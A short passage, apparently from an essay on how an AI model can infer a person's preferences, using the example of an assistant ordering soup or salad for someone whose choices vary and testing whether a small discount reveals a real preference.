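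If the variation is reasonable, the person may want exactly that split between soup and salad. Ordering soup every day would take away the variety, so the assistant should order each about half the time or let the person choose. It also should not assume that a 50p saving makes salad the better choice, because someone who cannot compare two options may still be unable to compare them when one is slightly cheaper.

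The assistant can test whether a discount changes what the person chooses. If they choose salad nearly every time once it is 50p cheaper, the soup and the salad were close to a tie, and little was at stake. If the split hardly changes even at £3 off, the assistant should not treat the two as interchangeable. The person may find them hard to compare, be unable to rank them or want some of each. In any of these cases, always ordering the cheaper lunch could deprive them of something that matters to them.
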